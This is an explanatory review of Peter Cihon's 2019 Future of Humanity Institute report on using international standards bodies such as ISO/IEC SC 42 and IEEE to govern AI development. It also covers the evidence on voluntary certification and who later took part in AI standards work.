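# Peter Cihon's 2019 Report on International Standards for AI

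## What was the report, and what problem did it address?

*Standards for AI Governance*, by Peter Cihon, is a 41-page technical report on how international standards could help govern AI research and development. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, released it in April 2019, when Cihon was a research affiliate of the institute's Center for the Governance of AI.

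Cihon argues that the world can begin setting common rules for AI without building a new institution. Standards bodies already help experts agree on technical rules, and trade law, governments and large companies spread those rules across borders. Cihon expected these bodies to write AI standards in any case. The risk was that they would leave out safety in basic research unless safety researchers and the leading AI labs, which were then mostly absent, took part.

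The Oxford center that Allan Dafoe founded in 2018, now called GovAI, became an independent non-profit in 2021. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew its staff's contracts.

### How an international standard comes about

Cihon borrows the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's definition of a standard as "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". An international standard is a document containing such a guide, agreed on by experts from many countries working in a recognised body. It may specify the dimensions of a shipping container or how a company should manage its information security. Nobody has to follow it unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

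Two bodies matter most for AI standards. One is a partnership between the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the American National Standards Institute. In 1987 ISO and IEC set up a joint committee for digital technology, JTC 1, which had published about 3,000 standards by 2019, including the JPEG format for digital photographs. Its subcommittee on AI is SC 42. The other body is the standards association of the engineers' organisation IEEE (IEEE SA), best known for its Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards. Countries take part in ISO/IEC through their national bodies, whereas an individual can join one of IEEE's AI ethics working groups by contacting it.

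An ISO/IEC standard goes through several drafts. Under the current rules, the 21st edition of the Directives (ISO/IEC 2026), the countries that participate in a committee first vote on whether to take up a proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five must promise to send experts. A working group then writes a working draft. Its members act as independent experts and do not represent their countries, as ISO explains in its guide to voting. National interests come in at the next stage, when the participating countries have at least eight weeks to comment on the committee draft. To settle its position, a national body usually convenes what ISO calls a mirror committee, a group of interested parties at home that follows the international committee's work.

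Once the committee's chair judges that the members have reached consensus, every national body can vote, including those that took no part in the drafting. They have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft and, if technical changes follow, six weeks to vote on the final text. To pass either vote, the text needs two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. If only the participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is the stricter requirement, since it means three-quarters must be in favour. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count.

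ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. It "need not imply unanimity". The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and the objectors can appeal but have no veto.

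Cihon thought this procedure suited AI, where experts disagree about which research is mature enough to turn into rules. Legislators hear a few witnesses and then impose an approach, whereas a standards committee keeps the experts arguing until most of them can accept a text, often after small changes. Cihon still saw standards as political, because technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each with different winners and losers. SC 42 began with a political bargain, which Cihon described three months after the report in a post for the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series. China and the United States both wanted to lead the subcommittee. The United States got the secretariat, the chair went to an American employee of the Chinese company Huawei, and the first meeting took place in Beijing.

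Cihon also saw speed as an advantage of standards. In the same post he wrote that a standard normally takes no more than four years from start to publication, whereas the privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, took nearly forty years to acquire any force. Four years is quick for an international agreement, but much less so for AI. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and was about to release GPT-4 four years later.

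### The race to the bottom

Cihon wanted standards to address a problem that began with competition between countries. Governments were publishing national AI strategies to attract researchers and companies, and he worried that they would speed up development without adding oversight to match. He feared a race to the bottom, in which each country keeps its rules light because stricter ones might drive industry elsewhere. Governments can feel this pressure even if no company moves or threatens to, because they know companies could leave.

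Labs trying to build advanced AI were spread across the world and followed very different safety procedures, and no global institution set even minimum rules for them. Cihon described possible harms ranging from biased systems to threats to human existence. He also cited forecasts by AI researchers, who expected machines to match people at many tasks within the decade and at most tasks within several decades, which left limited time to set up institutions.

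In a footnote, Cihon concedes that researchers seldom observe such a race, citing a 2004 article by the political scientist Claudio Radaelli. Policy and corporate investment have more inertia than people often assume. Cihon expects this inertia to be less likely to hold for AI because the stakes are so high. He offers no evidence for that, and high stakes could just as well push governments towards stricter rules.

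The same footnote sketches a slower scenario in which countries get better at training AI researchers and fail to provide oversight. This seems more plausible, but it is hardly a race, because regulation only has to lag behind the technology and no government has to weaken a rule. The difference matters for Cihon's argument because a government in a race cannot tighten its rules alone without losing industry, and so needs an international agreement, while one that has merely fallen behind could catch up by itself. International standards might still save that government time and give labs in different countries something in common, but they would be more a convenience than a necessity.

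Treaty organisations set standards for nuclear safety and international air travel, and Cihon thought a new body like these might well suit AI research. He left its design aside and concentrated on existing institutions, partly because scholars of global governance had found that non-state groups achieve more when they work with states and through existing structures. If states later created a specialised agency, it could adopt the standards already written. The main treaty on safety at sea, for instance, refers to ISO product standards.

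### What standards were meant to achieve

Cihon wanted to spread beneficial systems and practices, build trust among states and researchers, and make the development of advanced AI more efficient.

The first of these depends on what the standards contain. They could require AI systems to be secure and robust, to make explainable and less biased decisions, and to fail safely. If enough developers adopted them, Cihon suggested, funding might also shift away from opaque and unsafe methods, which would reduce risks from later systems. Other standards could govern how researchers work, including safety precautions during fundamental research, well before there is a product to sell. He hoped that following such rules repeatedly would make caution a habit.

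Negotiating standards could build trust, as could the finished text. A standards body gives rivals a place to reconcile their views, and a modest agreement on definitions or measurements can lead to a stronger one. Cihon's model was the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention provided a framework, and the Montreal Protocol followed, which countries adopted and enforced worldwide.

Trust also depends on what labs know about one another, but too much openness is dangerous. A lab that publishes an advanced system makes it available to everyone, including people who would misuse it, and in future even reporting what a system can do might carry serious risks. Cihon pointed to OpenAI's then-recent decision to release its language model GPT-2 only in a limited form. He therefore favoured partial openness, an idea from a 2017 paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future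 of Humanity Institute. A lab that publicly commits to a particular standard tells its competitors something about its practices without showing them the system. When it announced the report, the Future of Humanity Institute said the benefit was that labs could share threats and ways of mitigating them "while avoiding possible racing incentives". Competitors need to believe these commitments, so partial openness requires some way of checking that labs keep them.

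Efficiency is the goal that standards bodies have the longest record of meeting. Common standards lower barriers to trade, let products from different makers work together, and spare companies from solving the same problem twice. For AI, Cihon imagined systems that a company could deploy in many countries and that moderately skilled staff could set up with consistent tools.

Cihon recognised that this goal is in tension with the others. Cheaper deployment draws more money into research, and faster progress could intensify competition between labs until they cut back on precaution. This race between developers is separate from the race between regulators. Cihon responded that standards bodies can also write safety rules, backed by enforcement, and that greater trust among developers eases the pressure to race. He added that standards work would make AI development more efficient "regardless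 of intervention", so safety researchers would not slow it down by staying away.

That is a strong argument for taking part, but it does less to settle the worry about racing. According to Cihon, companies readily adopt standards that enlarge their markets or cut their costs, while safety standards for basic research need outside pressure. Advocates would therefore have to push for the standards that restrain AI, while companies would adopt the ones that speed it up anyway.

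### AI standards in January 2019

Cihon's survey of the field dates from January 2019, when SC 42 was very new. The joint committee had proposed it in 2017, and it first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), so SC 42 had produced little by the time of the survey. One working group had two early drafts, one on AI concepts and terminology and the other on a framework for describing machine-learning systems. Another had inherited older projects on big data, some of them already published. The group on trustworthiness, which Cihon considered the most relevant to safety, was preparing three technical reports instead of standards. Technical reports inform readers but set no requirements. These three were an overview of trustworthiness, a report on bias, and one on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how reliably they perform when conditions change. A fourth group was collecting use cases.

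IEEE had started in 2016 and was further along. Its P7000 series, which deals with ethical questions in AI and autonomous systems, had grown to fourteen projects, and Cihon estimated that the earlier ones were about a year from completion. Their subjects included a process for considering ethics during design, the privacy of schoolchildren's data and the rating of news sources. He highlighted two projects for people concerned with advanced AI. P7001 would define measurable levels of transparency, which might one day help inspectors monitor an agreement on AI development. P7009 would set out how to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely. IEEE was also developing a certification programme for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, though only organisations with a paid membership could help write it, and it was unclear whether outsiders would verify the results.

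Despite IEEE's lead, Cihon judged SC 42 the better long-term investment, mainly because governments and trade rules give ISO/IEC standards more force. Governments were already paying attention. A US executive order of February 2019 made leadership in international AI standards a priority. In China, a government institute had called in 2018 for universal standards to ensure AI's safety, and the country was coordinating 23 national AI standards projects. Cihon expected the politics to get harder, as they had in mobile telephony, where companies and their home countries were competing to get their patents into the 5G standard. AI standards had not reached that point, which was a reason to get involved early.

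In Cihon's summary, the projects under way at ISO/IEC were mostly meant to make markets work better, while IEEE's were mostly about ethics. Both bodies had projects that touched on safety, but these concerned the properties of AI systems. Neither had a project on the precautions a lab should take while doing fundamental research, and Cihon could find no precedent for such a standard in any field.

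## How could voluntary standards change what AI developers do?

Any rules a standards body wrote for careful research would be voluntary, so their effect would depend on what labs stood to gain or lose by following them. Cihon therefore classifies standards by the parties' incentives as well as by what each standard covers.

Some standards, which Cihon calls network standards, benefit everyone who shares them. For example, a phone is more useful if it can call any other phone, not just the same model. Other standards protect outsiders from harms such as pollution, but cost companies money to follow. Cihon calls these enforced standards, because companies are tempted to ignore them unless someone rewards or compels compliance. Either kind can be a product standard, which specifies a thing, or a process standard, which specifies how an organisation works.

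| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi (IEEE 802.11): how devices connect | ISO 9001: how a company manages quality |
| **Enforced** | CE marking: safety, health and environmental requirements for goods sold in the European Economic Area | ISO 14001: how an organisation manages its effects on the environment |

Network standards pose a coordination problem. If every other manufacturer uses one Wi-Fi protocol, a company that picks a different one mostly hurts itself. Companies may disagree about which version to adopt, since some will gain more than others, but once they have settled on one, they have little reason to switch. They need an institution to help them choose a standard, but not to enforce it.

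Enforced standards pose a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by ignoring the standard whatever the others do, but all are worse off if everyone ignores it. An outsider, such as a customer or a regulator, has to change the incentives and check who complies. Often an independent auditor checks compliance and issues a certificate. Companies may also certify themselves and face penalties if a regulator later finds their claims were false.

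### What a certificate has to be worth

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the reward must be. Two labs each choose whether to be careful or careless. Each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets ahead and earns 4, while its careful rival earns 0. An auditor may offer careful labs a certificate, worth *c* to its holder after the cost of the audit.

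| Lab A's earnings | Lab B is careful | Lab B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careless | 4 | 1 |
| Lab A is careful, no certificate | 3 | 0 |
| Lab A is careful, with certificate | 3 + *c* | *c* |

Without the certificate, Lab A earns 1 more by being careless, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both are careless and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each if both had been careful. With the certificate, a lab does better by being careful against a careful rival if 3 + *c* is more than 4, and against a careless rival if *c* is more than 1. So the certificate must be worth more than 1 in either case. If it is worth 2, a careful lab earns 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a careless one.

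This assumes that the auditor always catches careless labs. If a careless lab has a 50% chance of getting the certificate anyway, it can expect half the certificate's value without the effort. Being careful then gains only the other half, so the certificate must be worth more than 2 to justify the effort.

A certificate may also lose value as it spreads. Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, that a label becomes better known as more members join, but does little to identify the leaders once everyone holds it. If the certificate is worth 2 to a lab that holds it alone and only 0.5 once both labs have it, one lab will be careful and the other will stay careless. A government or customer that refuses to deal with uncertified labs avoids this problem, because a lab without a certificate still loses business however many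 others have one.

In basic research, *c* may be close to zero because early experiments have no buyers who could insist on a certificate, as a hospital can when it buys a diagnostic system. Cihon concludes that good conduct is harder to reward the further an activity is from an ordinary sale, so he expected safety standards for basic research to need outside pressure. If a lab also sells products, however, its customers could demand a certificate that covers the whole organisation, including its research, though they would have to care about risks that fall mostly on other people.

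Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction in his 2019 response to the report. He guessed that the most influential standards were network standards such as TensorFlow, a software library that makes it easier for everyone to develop AI. But their benefit comes from having any common standard at all, so he doubted that they could change a culture in ways unrelated to efficiency. Cihon did persuade him that enforced standards can matter, because organisations will often comply to get a certificate that builds consumers' trust, a reward that basic research lacks.

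Shah was less sure how standards would help with alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. If developers get only one attempt at it, they cannot test the rules first. But he thought they would more likely gain plenty of experience short of catastrophe, and could base useful rules on that.

### How standards spread

Trade law is the most international of the routes that Cihon describes. The World Trade Organization (WTO)'s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells member states to use international standards in their product regulations where suitable ones exist. This applies to existing regulations too, so a new standard can expose an old law to challenge. Governments must notify the WTO of their regulations, and other members can raise concerns or start a dispute. Cihon counts about 25,000 notices, 473 concerns and 6 disputes as of 2015. The small number of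 disputes might mean that governments settle most concerns by talking, though he adds that they have resolved few of the disputes.

The agreement also covers only products and the processes behind them, not fundamental research. Cihon reads it as letting governments depart from international standards when urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arise, if they notify the WTO at once and justify doing so. A government could put much of AI under one of those headings. Scholars disagree about whether the agreement covers purely digital goods. Cihon cites Alberto Oddenino, who thinks it could apply to cybersecurity standards, and Sam Fleuter, who regards digital products as services, which would put them outside it.

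Cihon hoped that WTO institutions might moderate a race to the bottom, but the agreement is poorly suited to this. It does not oblige countries to regulate their AI labs at all, and a country that goes further than the international standard may have to defend itself. Cihon thinks, however, that market pressure makes it unlikely that countries will leave an industry unregulated. Governments also do not always object when national standards diverge. Observers had argued that Chinese standards for cloud computing, industrial software and big data differed from international ones to help domestic companies, yet no country had challenged them under WTO rules.

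National law can give a standard more direct force. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes several ways. The US standard for children's car seats is binding law, whereas the US workplace safety regulator often refers to privately written standards from the American National Standards Institute. In the EU, a European standards body writes a harmonised standard to support a law on products. Companies need not follow the standard, but those that do are legally presumed to comply with that law. Cihon lists Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose regulations refer to international standards. These approaches all depend on a government's willingness to regulate, which he feared competition would weaken.

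Governments can also require standards for the products they buy. Public buyers in EU countries must draw on European or international standards where these exist. The US Department of Defense includes standards in its requests for proposals and contracts, then uses them to judge the supplier's work. However, its project managers decide whether to use a standard and can remove requirements they consider outside a project's scope. Purchasers have the most influence over what they buy, so procurement is more likely to affect a finished system than the research that led to it.

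Large companies put similar pressure on their suppliers. According to Potoski and Prakash, the US car industry requires its suppliers and their suppliers, many of which are abroad, to adopt ISO 14001. They also report that companies are more likely to adopt the standard when it is common in the countries they export to. Liston-Heyes and Heyes reviewed 20 years of studies on this link in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* They found substantial publication bias, which exaggerated the link in published studies, but a genuine effect remained after they corrected for it. Trade can therefore spread even a costly process standard to other countries, as long as buyers want it.

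Courts and insurers may provide another incentive. Cihon suggests that following a standard can protect a company in lawsuits and lower its insurance premiums, though his main source is a master's thesis on cybersecurity certification that he co-wrote. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that a standard can serve as a reference for what counts as reasonable behaviour, but notes that in medicine, complying with one does not necessarily absolve a person or company that causes harm. Liability also works less well for the worst accidents Cihon had in mind, which would be too rare to insure and too large to compensate.

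The last route starts with a strict rule in one large market. A multinational may find it cheaper to follow that rule everywhere than to run different systems in different countries. It then has a reason to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, because local competitors not bound by it have lower costs. After the United States regulated ozone-depleting chemicals, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face similar restrictions. Cihon saw the EU's data protection law spreading in the same way, and he expected AI rules to do so too because multinationals did much of the leading research. In both examples, though, a government had first passed a binding law, and DuPont might have had little reason to lobby if it could have ignored the American rule.

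### Whether certificates change conduct

Cihon's main precedents are two management standards. By 2017, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. Organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 for ISO 14001, even though certification can cost over $100,000 per facility.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a network standard in Cihon's typology, since companies adopt it largely to win business and work with others. It shows how widely a process standard can spread when companies want it. ISO 14001 is a better test of his argument, because companies that adopt it pay to reduce harm to other people. Cihon credits it with spreading good practice to middling companies that do not market themselves as green, but he concedes that it has not solved the larger environmental problems.

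The number of certificates shows how many organisations adopted a standard, but not whether they changed anything else. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and two colleagues (2021) took up this problem in *AI Certification*, which describes two ways certification can fail. An organisation may get the certificate without meeting its criteria, or meet criteria that do little to achieve the certificate's goal. To prevent the first failure, they recommend repeated assessments by independent experts who collect their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing.

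ISO 14001 could fail in both ways. A certified facility must set up an environmental management system and commit to improvement, but it does not have to prove that it breaks fewer rules. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified facilities broke fewer rules anyway. They studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance. Because facilities choose whether to seek a certificate, the researchers first modelled that choice, then estimated the certificate's effect, allowing for the choice and for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996.

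They concluded that certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1 to 14 points. Before statistical adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that the certified facilities would have done considerably worse than average without certification. That is possible, since facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but the result depends heavily on the model.

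Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 worked because outside audits stopped companies from joining and then ignoring the rules. They do not claim that it would work if the law were weaker. The facilities in the study already faced inspectors and fines, and those with more inspections were more likely to seek a certificate. This limits how far the precedent applies to AI, because no comparable law governed fundamental AI research when Cihon wrote.

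Other studies looked at pollution itself. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion analysis of over 3,000 US facilities by the same researchers, found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the rest. *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a book by Prakash and Potoski that was Cihon's main source on ISO 14001, likewise concludes that members on average pollute less and comply better. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found a more limited effect among American makers of transport equipment. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the 10% of sites with the largest releases, and it did not reduce off-site releases.

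Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, compared countries between 1991 and 2005. Across 138 countries, 1% more adoption of ISO 14001 was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide. They found no significant link with water pollution in the 72 countries with data. The researchers had expected this difference because they thought companies and regulators pay more attention to pollution that people can see. If they are right, certification will have the least effect where outsiders notice least, such as inside a research lab.

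The wider literature on ISO 14001 is mostly favourable, but much of it relies on people's impressions. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies. All 14 that examined the management of legal compliance found benefits, as did ten of the 16 on air pollution, but only two of the six on water pollution did. To measure environmental effects, 81% of the studies asked people for their impressions, and only 14% used emissions databases. Most of the people asked were environmental managers, who are often responsible for the certified system and have reason to think well of it. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) combined 53 studies covering 182,926 companies. It found a positive effect for ISO 14001 and a similar European scheme, and a larger one where the certification was more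 mature. Combining studies makes an estimate more precise but does not remove a bias that many of the studies share.

There is also direct evidence that some companies want the certificate more than the change. Ferron Vilchez (2016) analysed 1,961 manufacturing facilities in several countries and found that those whose environmental efforts were more symbolic were more likely to adopt ISO 14001. Auditors do not always refuse to certify such companies. Boiral and colleagues cite research describing some certifying firms in China, which held about a third of the world's certificates in 2013, as unscrupulous and driven by profit. In the example of the two labs, such companies are like careless labs that get the reward anyway, so the certificate has to be worth more before any lab benefits from being careful.

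Voluntary standards still seem more likely to have a modest effect than none, at least where there are real audits and a regulator in the background. But an effect isn't guaranteed. According to Potoski and Prakash, the chemical industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, had no discernible effect on its members' environmental performance.

### Certifying AI

Cihon and colleagues were fairly optimistic about the ISO 14001 evidence, and they thought certification could suit AI because developers know much more about their systems than outsiders do. Some qualities, such as bias, become visible only after many observations, which an organised third party can collect more easily than a single user. Assessors need inside information to judge others, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before releasing it. The same is true of the precautions a lab takes during research. Assessors also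 lacked good tools in 2021, when methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development.

Cihon and colleagues used public documents and three interviews to examine seven programmes and proposals, ranging from a European Commission White Paper to a Finnish online course. They judged self-certification to be the easiest to set up, but to give little assurance that a system met the criteria. They had more confidence in outside certification of whole organisations, because auditors have long experience of inspecting companies. They had almost no practical record to check these judgements against. For example, Malta's government had launched a scheme for certifying AI systems in summer 2020, and nobody had yet applied.

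None of the seven certified how an organisation manages a process, as ISO 14001 does, though a standard for careful research would need to. Cihon and colleagues did see a role for certifying research. Because it is hard to know in advance which techniques will turn out well, they advised focusing on people and institutions, for instance by requiring ethics training for developers. They also thought that certifying research programmes could help rival developers of very advanced AI trust one another. They wrote that this would have to happen while people were still in control, because once a system matched or exceeded human intelligence in many domains, people might be unable to correct any problems an assessor found.

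## What did the report ask labs and safety researchers to do, and did they do it?

Cihon recommended that AI labs and researchers join the standards committees, write some standards privately and transfer them later, study what to standardise and how to spread it, and use standards to make developers more careful. Large technology companies are now very active on the committees, but OpenAI and some other developers of advanced AI have mostly worked outside them.

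### Joining the committees

According to Cihon, influencing a standards body takes technical expertise, money, up-to-date information about its work and knowledge of its procedures. AI researchers had only the first two. Of the leading AI organisations in 2019, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that mirrors SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Very few people from these organisations volunteered for IEEE's AI ethics groups either, though Cihon based this on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another.

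A researcher could enter SC 42 by joining their country's mirror committee and then seeking a nomination to a working group. The US committee was open to any American its standards would materially affect, for an annual fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars. Cihon thought the report on the robustness of neural networks was the most valuable project to join. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, become a liaison to SC 42. Liaisons cannot vote on final standards, but they can propose new ones, comment on drafts and nominate experts.

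Joining an IEEE group was easier, but Cihon still ranked SC 42 higher. He found government regulations that required ISO standards and none that required IEEE ones. IEEE had declared only in 2017 that it followed the WTO's principles for international standards, and nobody had tested whether trade rules would apply to its work. Unlike IEEE, ISO also had experience with enforced standards such as ISO 14001. Governments have more say in ISO/IEC, and Cihon thought their involvement had made earlier enforced standards more effective.

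These advantages mattered less for fundamental research, which neither trade rules nor AI regulations covered. A first standard for careful research might therefore have been easier to write at IEEE, where researchers could sign up.

Cihon also thought a single expert could have unusual influence in a standards body, because the experts write a text that may later have legal force. By contrast, United Nations expert groups only give advice. An expert could also gain influence by working for a regulator, but would have to give up research.

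However, Cihon's clearest example of influence involves a large company. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it placed experts on several national committees, which then influenced the international one. A standards scholar told Cihon there was no academic work on how companies lobby ISO/IEC or IEEE, so he had little evidence of how a lone researcher would fare against them.

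### Who takes part now

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Several said that some Big Tech companies had significant influence, and some described the tactic Microsoft had used. Each country has one vote in ISO/IEC, so a company with experts on many national committees can affect many votes. One interviewee contrasted people whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours.

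Google and Microsoft stayed involved. In 2024, INCITS's *AI* page listed a Google employee as vice chair of the US mirror committee and a Microsoft employee as its international representative. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed IBM, Intel and Nvidia among the committee's members.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards work. These companies have no tradition of such work and little reason to learn it, because AI models from different companies rarely need to work together, whereas the internet could not function without common protocols. As Cihon's typology would predict, companies have less reason to take part when the standards are mainly meant to protect other people.

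OpenAI did join other efforts. In February 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among more than 200 members of a new US government consortium on AI safety standards (Insurance Journal, 2024). The consortium worked with the US standards agency, NIST. NIST's list of the consortium's members also includes METR, which evaluates AI models, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops benchmarks. So the labs were willing to discuss standards, but some preferred newer organisations that move faster and work more closely with them.

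The Partnership on AI did what Cihon suggested. Roberts and Ziosi report that it and MLCommons both have liaisons to ISO/IEC's AI committees.

Governments have since set up AI safety institutes, which employ technical experts to study and test advanced models. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, found that SC 42 had largely left the institutes out of its work. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, so an institute has to advise its own country's body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group. Fort thinks the institutes could help prevent industry from capturing the process, because they have the expertise to challenge companies and a duty to the public. A year later, Roberts and Ziosi still described the institutes' ties to standards bodies as weak.

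The European committee JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. It can adopt SC 42's international standards directly, so work on those may also shape how companies comply with European law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that JTC 21's standards may favour the large companies the Act is supposed to regulate, rather than citizens and smaller firms.

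Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had similar concerns about the international committees. SC 42 had 45 participating countries by 2025, but those from the Global South sent smaller delegations and often abstained from votes. Civil-society groups and small companies were also underrepresented, because taking part is expensive and time-consuming. Wider participation also caused problems, since some newcomers could not attend regularly and new people reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled.

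### What became of the projects

Researchers who wanted to influence the projects Cihon highlighted had more time than he expected. In June 2019, the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) listed the projects' planned dates in a joint submission to NIST. For the IEEE projects, these were the dates when the group's permission to work on the standard would expire.

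| Project | Date planned in 2019 | Published as |
|---|---|---|
| P7000, ethics in system design | December 2020 | IEEE 7000-2021 |
| P7001, transparency | December 2020 | IEEE 7001-2021 |
| P7003, algorithmic bias | December 2021 | IEEE 7003-2024 |
| P7009, fail-safe design | December 2021 | IEEE 7009-2024 |
| SC 42 report on neural-network robustness | August 2019 | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 |

ISO/IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, and SC 42 followed its robustness report with a second document, ISO/IEC 24029-2, in 2023. The standards on transparency and fail-safe design now exist too, but neither specifies what precautions a lab should take during research.

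### Is committee work worth researchers' time?

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process. That is a lot of time for a field with few safety researchers, especially if it takes them away from the research a good standard would depend on.

A lab can save its researchers much of this time by employing people to follow the committees. These staff can learn the procedures, ask researchers to comment on drafts, and bring a researcher to a meeting when the committee discusses that person's subject. Cihon pointed out that large companies may already have such teams, though they may focus on products. A wealthy lab can afford to hire these staff, so a shortage of researchers' time does not fully explain OpenAI's absence. Hiring them is less practical for a university group or a charity. Several of Roberts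 and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South, and said few existed.

### Writing standards elsewhere first

Second, Cihon recommended that labs, the Partnership on AI or temporary groups first develop software, benchmarks or safety procedures outside the standards committees, then turn the successful ones into international standards. ISO had adopted the C programming language from Bell Laboratories, PDF from Adobe and Open XML from Microsoft in this way. Small companies could do this too. A consortium of them had won ISO's approval for a rival to Open XML before Microsoft won approval for its own format.

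ISO and IEC's joint committee handles such transfers through its Publicly Available Specification route. An organisation first applies to become a recognised submitter. It can then put a specification it has already written to a vote of the national bodies. They had approved over a hundred such specifications by 2019. Cihon suggested that the Partnership on AI could apply if it began writing standards.

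Industry consortia and government safety institutes have since published guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often work much like standards, according to Roberts and Ziosi. For example, MLCommons has produced safety benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published technical reports.

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that standards bodies should try to keep up with AI development by using their faster procedures more. An ordinary ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. The Publicly Available Specification route is quicker but still slow compared with AI development, and it subjects a company's text to less scrutiny, so the company can more easily get rules that suit it. They would rather standards bodies write general rules on established issues and leave the detailed, fast-changing tests to outside partners. For instance, a standard could require a lab to evaluate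 its models, while MLCommons supplied the benchmark.

This division of labour seems more practical than moving every successful document into ISO. C, PDF and Open XML are also less encouraging precedents for safety than they look, because they are network standards, and their backers had good reason to seek ISO's approval. A lab that writes a costly safety procedure gains much less when ISO publishes it, unless its competitors then have to follow it too.

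### Deciding what to standardise

Cihon's third recommendation was for more research, and he sketched two standards as a starting point.

The first is a process standard for safety. Its simplest form would be a checklist that researchers complete before starting a project. They would record a precise specification of what the system should do, the measures taken to make it robust, and how they would monitor and control it (assurance). These three categories come from a 2018 article by DeepMind's safety team.

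Later versions would require more. One standard would define high-risk projects or sort projects into several risk levels. Another would set out the precautions for each level, and others would cover certification and monitoring. Eventually, an outside body might certify labs and check their conduct by monitoring researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. Cihon admitted that such enforcement might be novel.

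Cihon's second prototype is a common way to measure what AI systems can do. It could help decide which safety level applies to a project, or give countries a shared measure for an agreement. He compared it to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which support the Paris climate agreement. Researchers already had benchmarks for particular tasks, and one called GLUE combined nine tests of language understanding. Cihon wanted a framework that could cover many kinds of ability, but said it would have to wait for more fundamental research. Even then, a fixed test would become less useful as systems mastered it, so a slow committee might struggle to keep the measure current.

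Two months after the report, the joint submission to NIST, which named Cihon as a contact, took up the first prototype. It repeated his point about weak market demand and proposed the same checklist and risk levels, but researchers would fill in the checklist before implementing a system rather than before starting research. It left out the proposal to monitor computing hardware, and its five ideas for standards did not include the common measure of capability. These changes made the proposal easier for a government agency to accept, but moved it away from the early research that most concerned Cihon.

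The submission also suggested ways to get standards used. The government could announce that it would require them in future contracts, including standards for safety during research. This might partly make up for the lack of market demand. It could also set up a national testbed, where academics and companies would use public data and computing power to develop measurements and benchmarks.

A basic difficulty with the safety prototype is that standards usually spread practices that already work, and nobody knew which practices would make very advanced AI safe. Cihon answered that many labs wanted to build advanced AI but paid no attention to safety, so even tentative practices would be an improvement if nobody expected too much of them. That argument is reasonable for a checklist but less convincing for a certificate, which customers and governments may take as proof that a lab is safe.

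In a reply to *Seeking paid case studies on standards*, a forum post looking for people to study how standards work, a commenter argues that experts can write a standard without knowing how to make a system safe. If they agree that a technology makes a system dangerously unpredictable, they can write the standard so that the system has no way to comply. The law may then offer the company other routes to market, but those still involve expert scrutiny. This could work for a product that needs legal approval, but it would do little to stop an experiment inside a lab, which doesn't need approval.

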